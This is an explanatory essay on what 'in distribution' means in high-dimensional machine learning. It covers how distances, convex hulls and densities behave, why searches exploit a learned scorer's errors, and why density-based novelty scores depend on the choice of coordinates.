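# What Counts as In-Distribution in High Dimensions, and How It Depends on the Representation

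## What it means for an input to be in distribution

In machine learning, an input is "in distribution" if it resembles the data a model learned from, and "out of distribution" (OOD) otherwise. The distinction matters because people measure a model's accuracy on data like its training data, and the result is weak evidence of its accuracy on other data. A hospital might use the distinction to decide which scans a diagnostic model should pass to a doctor. Chemists, protein designers and developers of language models use it when they search through many candidates for the one that a model scores highest. They try to keep the search among candidates that resemble the training data, where they have some reason to believe the score.

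Describing an image or a large molecule takes thousands of numbers, and even a huge training set fills almost none of a space with that many dimensions. Every new input therefore differs from the training examples in some respect. Whether it counts as in distribution depends on which features one compares and how one measures distance.

### Distributions, samples and support

A probability distribution assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of a process, and a sample is a finite set of draws from it. If the process is picking an adult at random and measuring their height, the distribution covers every possible height, and a thousand measured heights are a sample. Because height is continuous, any exact height has probability zero. For continuous quantities, statisticians therefore work with density, the probability per unit of length (or of area or volume, in more dimensions). Adding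 up the density over a region gives the region's probability.

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability. For a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the support is that interval. For a normal distribution, the bell curve, the support is the entire real line, because the density becomes tiny far from the mean but never reaches zero. A finite sample gives only partial evidence of where the support ends.

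All of this describes a source of data, but a single input does not reveal which source it came from. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source has the same mean but a standard deviation of, say, 0.01. Draws from the second source fall close to 0, where the training data are densest. Their average log-density under the training distribution is about −0.92, against −1.42 for actual training draws, so by that measure they look more typical of the training distribution than its own draws do. Someone who received the value 0.005 and didn't know about the second source would have no reason to find it odd.

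With real data, the boundary is even vaguer. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training inputs are unambiguously in distribution. By convention, researchers count held-out test images from the same collection as in distribution and images from another collection as OOD. One could instead call a set of inputs OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a fixed threshold. That definition is clear, but it applies only to sets, and the result depends on the model. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal distinguish four kinds of data that are called OOD and warn that progress on one kind can be mistaken for progress on all of them.

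Calling a single input "in distribution" is a loose way of saying that it looks like a draw from the training distribution. That judgement requires a representation and a measure of likeness, and changing either can reverse it.

### Representations and distances

A representation (also called a feature map or embedding) is a function that turns an input into a list of numbers. In the pixel representation, a 32-by-32 colour photograph of a cat is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of those numbers, even though it still shows the same cat.

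The same photograph can be stored as a compressed file, which is a string of bytes. Even the length of the string is informative, since a picture of a plain sky compresses to fewer bytes than one of a crowd. Zhang and Wischik discuss a detector by Serrà and colleagues that adds this length, in bits, to the base-2 logarithm of the image's estimated density. This corrects for the tendency of density models to assign higher densities to simple pictures.

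The photograph can also pass through a neural network, whose intermediate layers each produce a list of numbers, called features. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier into a feature extractor and a last layer that turns features into class scores. Training shapes the features to separate the training classes, so features trained only to tell trucks from cars may not capture what distinguishes a dog from both.

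After choosing a representation, one still has to choose how to measure closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. The points (2, 2) and (20, 20) are about 25 units apart, but their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. Li and colleagues used cosine similarity between text embeddings of image category names to judge which unfamiliar categories resembled those a classifier was trained on.

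Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean of the data, with each direction scaled by how much the data vary along it:

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the data are people's heights and weights, both in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.9. Anna is at (2, 2), much taller and heavier than average. Ben is at (1, −1), somewhat tall and somewhat light. Ben is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, at 1.41 against Anna's 2.83. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point $(a, b)$ is $(a^2 + b^2 - 1.8ab)/0.19$. Taking square roots gives distances of 2.05 for Anna and 4.47 for Ben, which reverses their order. Neither of Ben's numbers is unusual alone, but tall people in these data are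 nearly always heavy, and Ben is light for his height.

### Learned scorers, and why a search finds their errors

A learned scorer is a model trained on examples to predict how good an input is. For example, a reward model rates a language model's answers, and a property predictor estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. The objective is what the scorer is meant to measure, and the score is only an estimate of it.

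Training pulls the score towards the objective only at the training inputs. Suppose the examples are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line $y = x$ and the curve $y = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$ both fit them exactly. The two differ by 0.375 at $x = 1.5$, which is between the examples, and by 720 at $x = 10$. The data don't favour either one, so a scorer's accuracy far from the examples depends on whether its built-in assumptions suit the problem. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) states that without any assumptions, outputs on OOD inputs can be arbitrarily bad.

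In practice, accuracy often declines gradually. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing amounts, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. A model's confidence may be a poor indicator of this decline. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

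Errors of this kind can be rare and still ruin a search. Suppose a scorer is accurate on 999 of every 1,000 candidates and scores the remaining one far too high. A test on 200 random candidates would most likely miss the flaw. But a search that draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one will select an overscored candidate whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. With 10,000 candidates, it is nearly certain.

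Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe the same mechanism in language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. As N grows, the selected answer is increasingly likely to be an atypical one whose score comes partly from spurious features such as formatting, and experiments find that true quality can rise at first and then fall. An optimiser that follows the scorer's gradient doesn't depend on chance to find such inputs, because each step moves the candidate in a direction that raises the score. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) attributes bad designs to this process, in which the scorer overestimates unfamiliar inputs and the optimiser moves towards them.

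High average accuracy does not guarantee that a model can be used to find a good minimum. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Any function in the class can be learned to high average accuracy from a moderate number of samples, and its minimum can be found efficiently if the function can be queried freely. Yet no algorithm that has only the samples can guarantee finding a point whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the coordinates that samples almost never reveal, even though the function's values at nearly all other inputs are easy to predict. Qian and colleagues prove that, for a few standard algorithms, accuracy along the optimiser's path is enough.

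The usual rule is to keep the search within the training data's support. By this people mean staying where training points are reasonably plentiful, which depends on the choice of representation and distance. The literal support is a poor guide. If the data follow a normal distribution, the support is the whole space and the rule excludes nothing. If the support does have an edge, nobody knows where it is. The rule can also exclude the best candidates, since they may lie where data are scarce. Yu and colleagues object to an earlier method for this reason. The method holds the whole distribution of selected answers close to the model's usual output, and so blocks some better answers that are only slightly unusual.

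### How an OOD detector works, and what AUROC measures

An OOD detector is a procedure for judging whether an input is like the training data. Its designer picks a representation, fits a description of the training data in it, and defines a novelty score that should be higher for less familiar inputs. The detector flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. One common detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simpler measure, the classifier's highest class probability, and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. This method can wrongly flag familiar data. For example, a classifier may be unsure how to label a photograph that shows several objects, even if the photograph comes from the training source.

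Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but raises more false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more novel than a random familiar one. If three familiar inputs have novelty scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs have scores of 3 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

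An AUROC measures how well a detector separates two particular datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel's highest-probability detector reached 0.95 at telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes. With a model that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it reached only 0.61 at telling the newspaper's words from those of weblogs.

If both sources were known, the best possible score would be the likelihood ratio, the density of the input under the OOD source divided by its density under the training source. The OOD source is usually unknown, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that, degenerate cases aside, every score has some OOD source against which it does no better than chance. To illustrate the proof, suppose the training data form a round cloud in the plane and the detector scores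 each point by its distance from the centre. Rotating each point around the centre until it lies due east gives an OOD source whose points all fall on one ray. Their distances have the same distribution as those of the training data, so the AUROC is 0.5. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is also impossible whenever the supports of the two sources overlap.

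AUROC is less informative when the inputs come from a search, because it averages over random OOD inputs and a search does not pick inputs at random. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 may still misclassify a small region of novel inputs as in-distribution. If the scorer also scores inputs in that region too highly, a long enough search will tend to end up there.

### Three questions that people run together

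People who use a detector to guard a scorer usually hope to learn three things at once: whether the input came from the training distribution, whether it lies near the training points, and whether the scorer will be right about it. Zhang and Wischik's narrow source shows that an input can lie near the training points without coming from the training distribution.

A toy problem in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) shows that a model can be correct on an input far from its training data. Each input has two numbers, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from a little noise. The input (1, 1000) is very far from the data when measured on both numbers, but a model that has learned the rule classifies it correctly, and the input is ordinary in a representation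 that keeps only the first number. The training data cannot determine whether a detector should flag this input, because the true rule could reverse once the second number passes 100. In that case the input would look just as ordinary in that representation, but the model would get it wrong.

Classifiers also make errors at distance zero, on their own training data. In experiments by Guérin and colleagues, one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of every test image, and counted how many of a classifier's mistakes it would catch. The detector missed more than 7% of all mistakes in most runs, even when the OOD images showed new classes, which the classifier is bound to get wrong. It missed more when the OOD images were merely altered, for example by blurring or brightening, and it also rejected many images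 that the classifier had labeled correctly.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that are good at detecting OOD inputs are also good at detecting avoidable error, the part of a model's error that the best possible predictor would not make. The paper ranked fourteen methods on both tasks. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the OOD images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04, or almost none, when they were very different. On a set of face photographs with several age guesses each, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.47. How much an OOD verdict reveals about a model's errors therefore seems to vary a good deal with the data, and a detector's AUROC alone does not show how much it reveals on a given dataset.

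## Theory: how little of a high-dimensional space a sample covers

A sample of a single quantity covers the range between its smallest and largest values. With a thousand measured heights, the chance that the next person's height falls outside that range is 2 in 1,001. The convex hull extends this idea to more dimensions. It consists of all weighted averages of the training points, which in the plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Many researchers call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. In high dimensions, however, the hull is a poor boundary for "in distribution" because it contains almost none of the distribution the training points came from.

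### How many points the hull needs to contain a new one

The calculation uses the half-space depth of a point $x$, which is the smallest probability that can lie on one side of a flat boundary through $x$. Call this depth $q$. If none of the N training points fall on the side with probability $q$, then $x$ is outside their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. The chance that the hull contains $x$ is therefore at most $Nq$. *Cramér transform, half-space depth and threshold phenomena for convex bodies* (Pafis, 2026) quotes a theorem by Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser that gives bounds in both directions. The number of training points needed for $x$ to have an even chance of being in the hull is between $1/(2q)$ and $(3d+1)/q$, where $d$ is the dimension.

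For standard normal data, the depth of a point is the area under the standard bell curve beyond the point's distance from the centre. For data spread uniformly over a ball, it is the smallest share of the ball that a flat cut through the point can remove. The table shows the theorem's results for a point at the median distance from the centre, so half of all new draws lie farther out.

| Dimension | Points needed, standard normal data | Points needed, uniform data in a ball |
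|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90,000 to 11 million | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^11 to 10^14 | 6 × 10^40 to 2 × 10^43 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^25 | 10^95 to 7 × 10^97 |

The ball needs more points because nearly all of its volume is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, half of that volume lies beyond 99.3% of the radius, and a shape with flat faces needs an enormous number of corners to reach that far out in every direction.

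Limit theorems describe the same growth. Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes*, showed that for normal data the hull holds almost none of the distribution when N is well below a threshold of about $e^{d/2}$, and almost all of it when N is well above. This is because a typical point lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, where the depth is roughly $e^{-d/2}$. For uniform data in a cube, the threshold is about $2.14^d$. For a ball, Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, found that when N grows like $(d/2x)^{d/2}$, the share of the ball inside the hull tends to $e^{-x}$. These results are asymptotic and ignore factors that grow more slowly than the leading term. At $d = 20$, for example, $e^{d/2}$ is only about 22,000, which is below the range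 in the table.

The same pattern holds for every log-concave distribution, a class of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal and the uniform distribution on any convex shape. In *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures* (2025), Giannopoulos and Tziotziou proved that $e^{Cd\ln d}$ points, for some constant $C$, are always enough for the hull to contain most of the probability. Earlier work had shown that with up to $e^{cd}$ points, for a smaller constant $c$, the hull's share of the probability goes to zero as $d$ grows.

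Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) give a much lower threshold in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They state that for uniform data in a ball, a new point falls inside the hull once N exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, which is 51 points in 20 dimensions. They credit the result to Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. The threshold can't be right for a new point, because by the depth bound, 51 points capture a point at the median radius with probability at most 2 in a trillion. The 1988 theorem concerns a different event, that at least one of the N points lies in the hull of the others. This happens with far fewer points, because it takes only one unusually central point. The share of the ball within 0.71 of its radius is $2^{-d/2}$, and a point at that radius also has a depth of about $2^{-d/2}$. So when N is near $2^{d/2}$, the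 sample probably includes one point that central, and there are just enough other points to surround it. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion, since a new point needs far more data to fall inside the hull than the paper claims.

If being in distribution meant being inside the hull, almost every new draw would count as out of distribution. This happens even far from the edge of the distribution. Pafis proved that a convex body shrunk to half its size around its centre still contains points that need exponentially many samples to capture. The hull can also contain inputs unlike any in the data. For example, the hull of any training set that contains two photographs also contains their average, which is a double exposure. Balestriero and colleagues found real test images outside the hull of their training sets and point out that models perform very well on such inputs, so hull membership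 is a poor guide to accuracy.

### When every training point is about equally far away

One could instead ask how far a candidate is from the nearest training point. This works only if "nearest" means something. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues gave a condition under which it stops doing so. Let $D_d$ be the distance between a random query and a random data point in $d$ dimensions. Suppose that for some positive power $p$,

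$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D_d^{\,p})}{(\mathbb{E}[D_d^{\,p}])^2}\to 0 \quad\text{as } d\to\infty .$$

Then, for a fixed number of data points, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest one tends to 1.

Independent coordinates meet the condition. If two points have independent standard normal coordinates, their squared distance is a sum of $d$ terms, each with mean 2 and variance 8, so its mean is $2d$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{8d}$. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{2/d}$ of the mean, which is 14% in 100 dimensions and 1.4% in 10,000. Independence isn't necessary, though. Beyer and colleagues list cases that meet the condition even though every coordinate is correlated with every other, and cases that meet it even though each added coordinate varies less than the last.

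They also simulated a million points with uniform coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 queries. In one dimension, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it was only four times as far. The effect was milder on a real collection of about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers that summarised its colours. For 15% of queries, at least half of the collection was within three times the distance of the nearest image. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) reached the same conclusion by comparing the nearest distance with the average distance, so using the farthest point doesn't matter much.

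Near and far points can remain distinguishable when the data form tight, well-separated clusters. If the query falls inside a cluster, the points of that cluster are clearly closer than the rest, although they may be hard to tell apart from one another. Beyer and colleagues stress that the query has to fall inside a cluster, because otherwise the clusters themselves become about equally far away. New data from the training source may do so, but a candidate constructed by a search is not guaranteed to. The contrast between near and far can also persist when the data vary in only a few ways. When the simulated points had 100 coordinates but all lay on one plane, the contrast was about as large as in two dimensions.

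A small relative difference in distance can still be informative. For standard normal data in 10,000 dimensions, two random points are about 141 apart, with a standard deviation of only 1. A training point at a distance of 134 is just 5% closer than usual, but that is seven standard deviations, which would hardly ever happen by chance. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) analyses noisy data in which the relative contrast vanishes, but in some settings distances still almost always identify a point's true neighbour. Distances can therefore remain useful despite concentration, though a threshold such as "within 10% of the usual distance" may accept nearly everything.

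### Estimating the support with balls

In 1980, Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed estimating the support as the union of balls of radius $r$ around the training points. A candidate counts as inside if its nearest training point is within $r$. As $N$ grows, the estimate converges to the true support if $r$ shrinks to zero slowly enough that $Nr^d$ goes to infinity. Shrinking $r$ removes the excess border around the data, and the growth of $Nr^d$ increases the number of points per ball, so that the gaps close.

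For data spread evenly in $d$ dimensions, the smallest radius that leaves no gaps is around $(\ln N/N)^{1/d}$, and the error in locating the boundary is about the same size. Halving the error takes roughly $2^d$ times as much data, which is four times in two dimensions, a million times in 20 and $10^{30}$ times in 100.

Suppose a million sample points lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the balls around them must cover at least half of it. Even if no two balls overlapped and none stuck out of the cube, their radius would have to be at least 0.0004 in two dimensions, 0.58 in 20 and 2.15 in 100. With a billion points, the radius in 100 dimensions would still have to be at least 2.01. But in 100 dimensions, almost all of the volume of balls this large lies outside the cube. A union large enough to include most draws from the distribution therefore also includes a vast region where the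 distribution has zero probability.

The convergence theorem doesn't determine which radius to use for a given sample, because if one sequence of radii satisfies its conditions, so does a sequence with every radius ten times as large. Suppose the data are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and from 20 to 30, and the candidate is 15. A radius of 1 excludes it, while a radius of 5 includes it. We can't determine from the sample whether the gap is real or just hasn't been sampled yet. A common remedy is to choose the radius that covers a set share of held-out data, such as 95%. This controls how often the method rejects familiar inputs, but it doesn't limit how much empty space the balls cover.

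The metric is also a choice. Suppose a training molecule has a mass of 300 and a charge of 0. Candidate A has mass 301 and charge 2, and candidate B has mass 310 and charge 0. In these units, A is about 2.2 from the training molecule and B is 10. If a chemist records mass in hundreds, A is 2.0 away and B is only 0.1. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is reasonable, but it treats a typical variation in mass as equal to a typical variation in charge, and the objective may be much more sensitive to one than to the other.

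### A large novelty in one coordinate

Even a sensible scaling can hide a change that matters. Take standard normal data and a candidate that is ordinary in every coordinate except one, where it sits 6 standard deviations from the mean. By that coordinate alone it is extraordinary, since only about 2 in a billion genuine draws are as far out. Now measure its distance from the centre. A typical squared distance is $d$, and the candidate's is about $d - 1 + 36$, so its distance is $\sqrt{d+35}$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$. The distance of genuine draws varies with a standard deviation of about 0.71, whatever the dimension. The candidate's excess, in those standard deviations, is therefore

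$$\frac{\sqrt{d+35}-\sqrt{d}}{0.71}.$$

This is about 2.3 when $d = 100$, 0.8 when $d = 1{,}000$ and 0.25 when $d = 10{,}000$. In the last case, about 40% of genuine draws are farther from the centre than the candidate. The unusual coordinate would have to be about 21 standard deviations from its mean to put the candidate's distance from the centre three standard deviations above the average.

A search can exploit this. In 10,000 dimensions, a rule that accepts anything within two standard deviations of the usual distance still accepts a point that started at that distance after eight of its coordinates are changed to 6. If the search changes only one coordinate to 6, it can keep the point at exactly the usual distance by shrinking the other coordinates by less than 0.2%.

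A different measure could still detect the candidate from the same data. Only about 1 in 50,000 genuine draws has any coordinate beyond 6, so a detector that used the largest coordinate would flag the candidate. But that detector would miss an ordinary point whose coordinates had all grown by 10%, because no single coordinate would look unusual, even though the point's distance from the centre would rise by about 14 standard deviations.

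Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, ran a simulation close to this example. They estimated the mean and covariance from 5,000 training points in 2,000 dimensions, about the size of the features in a common image classifier. They then tested on new draws and on OOD points shifted by 8 along one axis, and concluded that Mahalanobis distance could not separate the two groups, although a shift of 32 was easy to detect. They attribute the failure at 8 to the small sample, which gives a poor estimate of the covariance. That is part of the problem, but most of it is dilution, which more data cannot fix. Their test statistics imply a gap between the groups of about 0.8 standard deviations with 5,000 training points and 0.97 with 50,000, and even the exact covariance would only raise it to 1.0.

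Using fewer dimensions reduces the dilution, provided they are the right ones. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) trained image classifiers to rely on the most relevant subset of their features, then measured distances in that subset. This lowered the average error rate on a standard benchmark by about 16% compared with the best earlier distance-based method. However, features that suit classification may still leave out information that a scorer's objective depends on.

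### The reply that real data have few dimensions

The usual objection to this argument is that real data do not fill the space they lie in. A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of variables needed to describe it. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have thousands of pixel values each, but if only the angle changes, their intrinsic dimension is 1. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that many high-dimensional datasets used in practice have low intrinsic dimension, which greatly reduces distance concentration. It also notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers remain fairly accurate on high-dimensional data.

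The reply does weaken the results about distances. In Beyer and colleagues' example of points on a plane, concentration depends on how many ways the data vary, not on how many numbers describe them. Similarly, if the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $k$, the radius that Devroye and Wise's balls need to cover the surface shrinks at a rate set by $k$, not $d$. Dilution is weaker as well. With only 20 independent directions of variation, a candidate that is 6 standard deviations out in one of them is easy to notice, because its distance from the centre is about 4.2 standard deviations above the average distance.

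How much this helps depends on how low the dimension is. Even with $k = 20$, halving the radius takes about a million times as much data. A low fractal dimension, a standard measure, can also be misleading. Beyer and colleagues consider points drawn from the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Because the corners are isolated points, their fractal dimension is 0. Yet unless the sample includes a large share of all the corners, the distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours become nearly equal, even more so than for points spread through the cube. When they tried to estimate the fractal dimension of two real datasets, the method failed because dividing each axis once already put most of the points in separate cells. They concluded that these datasets were probably truly high-dimensional.

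Low intrinsic dimension barely changes the hull result. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, but a new point on it is never a weighted average of other points on the circle, however many there are, even though its nearest neighbour gets closer as the sample grows. The hull result depends instead on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. In simulations by Balestriero and colleagues, adding dimensions made no difference when the data stayed in a flat four-dimensional subspace. When the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that bent through all the available dimensions, it took more points for the hull to contain a new one as the dimension rose.

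Even when the training data have low intrinsic dimension, a search can move off the surface they occupy. If that surface is 20-dimensional and the space has 3,000 dimensions, then 2,980 independent directions lead off the surface at every point, and the training examples contain no information about how the objective changes along them. A detector can flag a candidate that has left the surface, but not if its radius is too large or its representation drops the direction in which the candidate moved.

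## Theory: no measure of typicality survives every change of coordinates

Distances depend on the units used to record each feature. Probability density also depends on the coordinates, even though it comes from the data rather than from a chosen distance measure. This is because density is probability per unit of volume, and a change of coordinates changes the volumes.

Suppose a factory makes square steel rods between 0 and 1 centimetre wide, and the width $x$ has probability density $2x$, so wide rods are more common. Rod A is 0.9 wide and rod B is 0.1 wide. The probability density is 1.8 at A and 0.2 at B, so A looks nine times as typical. An engineer might instead describe each rod by its weight per metre, which is proportional to $x^2$, or by its stiffness, which is proportional to $x^4$. Each of these three numbers determines the other two. Yet the two rods have the same probability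 density when described by weight, and B's is 81 times A's when they are described by stiffness.

The stiffness scale squeezes the narrow rods together. Rods narrower than 0.1 make up 1% of production but occupy only a ten-thousandth of the stiffness scale, so their average density there is 100. In general, if $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates, the new density is the old one divided by the amount of local stretching:

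$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which $f$ scales a tiny volume around $x$. In one dimension it is the slope of $f$. With $z = x^2$, the slope is $2x$ and the density of $z$ is 1 everywhere. With $z = x^4$, the slope is $4x^3$ and the density of $z$ is $1/(2x^2)$, which is 0.62 for A and 50 for B.

A detector that rejects the 5% of rods with the lowest probability density would reject those narrower than 0.22 if it computed density over width, and those wider than 0.97 if it computed density over stiffness. In the second case, it would reject the best candidates in a search for the stiffest rod.

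### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, distinguish an object from a recording of it. A camera turns a cup into a list of numbers, and another device could produce a different list. If an invertible function converts each list into the other, they contain the same information, and the correct label for both is "cup". Le Lan and Dinh propose holding novelty detectors to the same standard as classifiers, so that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should classify an input the same way after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates.

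One could reject this principle. In classification, the labels determine the right answer for each object, whatever coordinates describe it. A novelty detector usually has no labelled examples of novelty, so its designer may be able to express which differences matter only through the choice of coordinates. But anyone who takes this view has to defend that choice, and Le Lan and Dinh note that researchers working on density-based detection rarely do.

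Density violates the principle. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, some invertible map makes it uniform, so all points have the same density. In one dimension, the map replaces each value with the share of the data below it. For the rods that share is $x^2$, which is why A and B have equal densities by weight. In more dimensions, the map replaces the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile among points that have the same first coordinate, and so on.

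Anna and Ben come from data in which height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. The map sends Anna, who is tall and heavy, to about (0.98, 0.68) and Ben, who is light for his height, to (0.84, 0.0000065). The density is 1 throughout the square, so it no longer distinguishes them. Ben is extremely close to an edge, but the strip between him and that edge contains just as many people as an equally thin strip through the middle of the square.

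Another construction gives every point whatever density one likes. Let $s(x)$ be the desired density, which must be continuous and stay above some positive number. Leave all the coordinates alone except the last, and replace that one with

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt .$$

The slope of the new coordinate is $p/s$, so dividing the old density $p$ by this slope gives the new density, $s$. For the rods, choosing $s(x) = 1/(2x^2)$ produces the stiffness scale. Even if each input consists of thousands of numbers, changing the coordinate for one of them is enough to reverse the entire ranking.

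The rods have one coordinate and their density is exact, so none of this depends on high dimension or on errors in estimating the density. Estimation errors add a further problem that can be hard to notice. Zhang and colleagues imagine a source that produces a million different inputs equally often and never produces another 10,000. Suppose a model moves 1% of the probability from the real inputs to the impossible ones. Each impossible input then has a slightly higher probability than each real one, yet the model's average log-probability on real data falls only from −13.816 to −13.826.

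### Why the typical set does not help

In many dimensions, the densest point can be quite unlike the data. Standard normal data in 10,000 dimensions are densest at the centre, but nearly all draws lie about 100 away from it. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed a different test, after finding that image models gave some unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. The test uses the typical set, the points whose log-density is close to the distribution's average log-density. With a tolerance $\epsilon$, an input $x$ passes if

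$$\left|\log p(x)-\mathbb{E}[\log p(X)]\right|\le\epsilon .$$

The centre of the normal distribution fails, because its log-density is 5,000 above the average.

The test still uses densities, so a change of coordinates can make it fail. When the density is uniform on a unit cube, every log-density is 0, the average is 0 and every input passes. The second construction can also make the test err on chosen inputs. If a ball of ordinary inputs has 20% of the probability, we can choose coordinates in which the density is 0.1 inside the ball and 1 elsewhere, with a smooth transition. The average log-density is then about −0.46. Ordinary inputs inside the ball differ from this average by 1.84, while everything outside, including all the inputs the test should reject, differs by only 0.46.

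Fixing the distribution in advance does not prevent this. Some methods train a network so that its features follow a standard normal distribution, whose improbable regions are well known. But Le Lan and Dinh proved that with two or more coordinates, a continuous invertible map can exchange the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution.

The proof first makes the density uniform, then applies a linear stretch if needed to fit a disc centred midway between the two points. It rotates the disc by an angle that depends on distance from the centre. The angle is a half turn at the two points, which swaps them, and falls to zero at the disc's edge. This rotation preserves area, so the density stays uniform, and reversing the earlier steps restores the original distribution with the two points swapped. Features can therefore follow an exact normal distribution even when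 a strange input has typical feature values and an ordinary input has extreme ones.

Zhang and colleagues separately object that preferring the typical set is arbitrary. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses consists of sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of the set's sequences with the all-heads sequence would increase the set's probability without changing its size. So the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify rejecting 100 heads.

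Most people would still find 100 heads suspicious, and with good reason, because a two-headed coin would produce that sequence every time. There is no comparable explanation for one particular jumbled sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails.

### A ratio of densities does survive

The ratio of the training density to the density of a named alternative stays the same under a change of coordinates, because the change divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant. Suppose the alternative is a second factory whose rods are equally likely to have any width from 0 to 1. Each pair of values in the table lists rod A first, then rod B.

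| Coordinate | Training density | Second factory's density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width, $x$ | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1 and 1 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Weight, $x^2$ | 1 and 1 | 0.56 and 5 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Stiffness, $x^4$ | 0.62 and 50 | 0.34 and 250 | 1.8 and 0.2 |

Changing coordinates therefore doesn't affect whether a rod looks more like the first factory's output than the second's. The answer does depend on the alternative. If the second factory's rods were instead spread evenly over the stiffness scale, the ratios would be 0.62 and 50. Le Lan and Dinh point out that scoring inputs by density alone amounts to using a ratio whose alternative is uniform in the current coordinates. Someone who changes the coordinates and still scores by density therefore changes the alternative, perhaps without noticing.

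The probability of a given region also survives, since 1% of the rods are narrower than 0.1 whichever coordinates we use, but somebody has to choose the region. Mahalanobis distance survives linear changes, such as a switch from centimetres to inches, but not nonlinear ones. By width, A is 0.99 standard deviations from the mean and B is 2.40. By stiffness, they are 1.08 and 1.12 away, so the difference almost disappears.

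Zhang and colleagues proved that every score fails against some OOD source, so a detector needs an alternative to test against. The density ratio is the best possible score for a single known alternative, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

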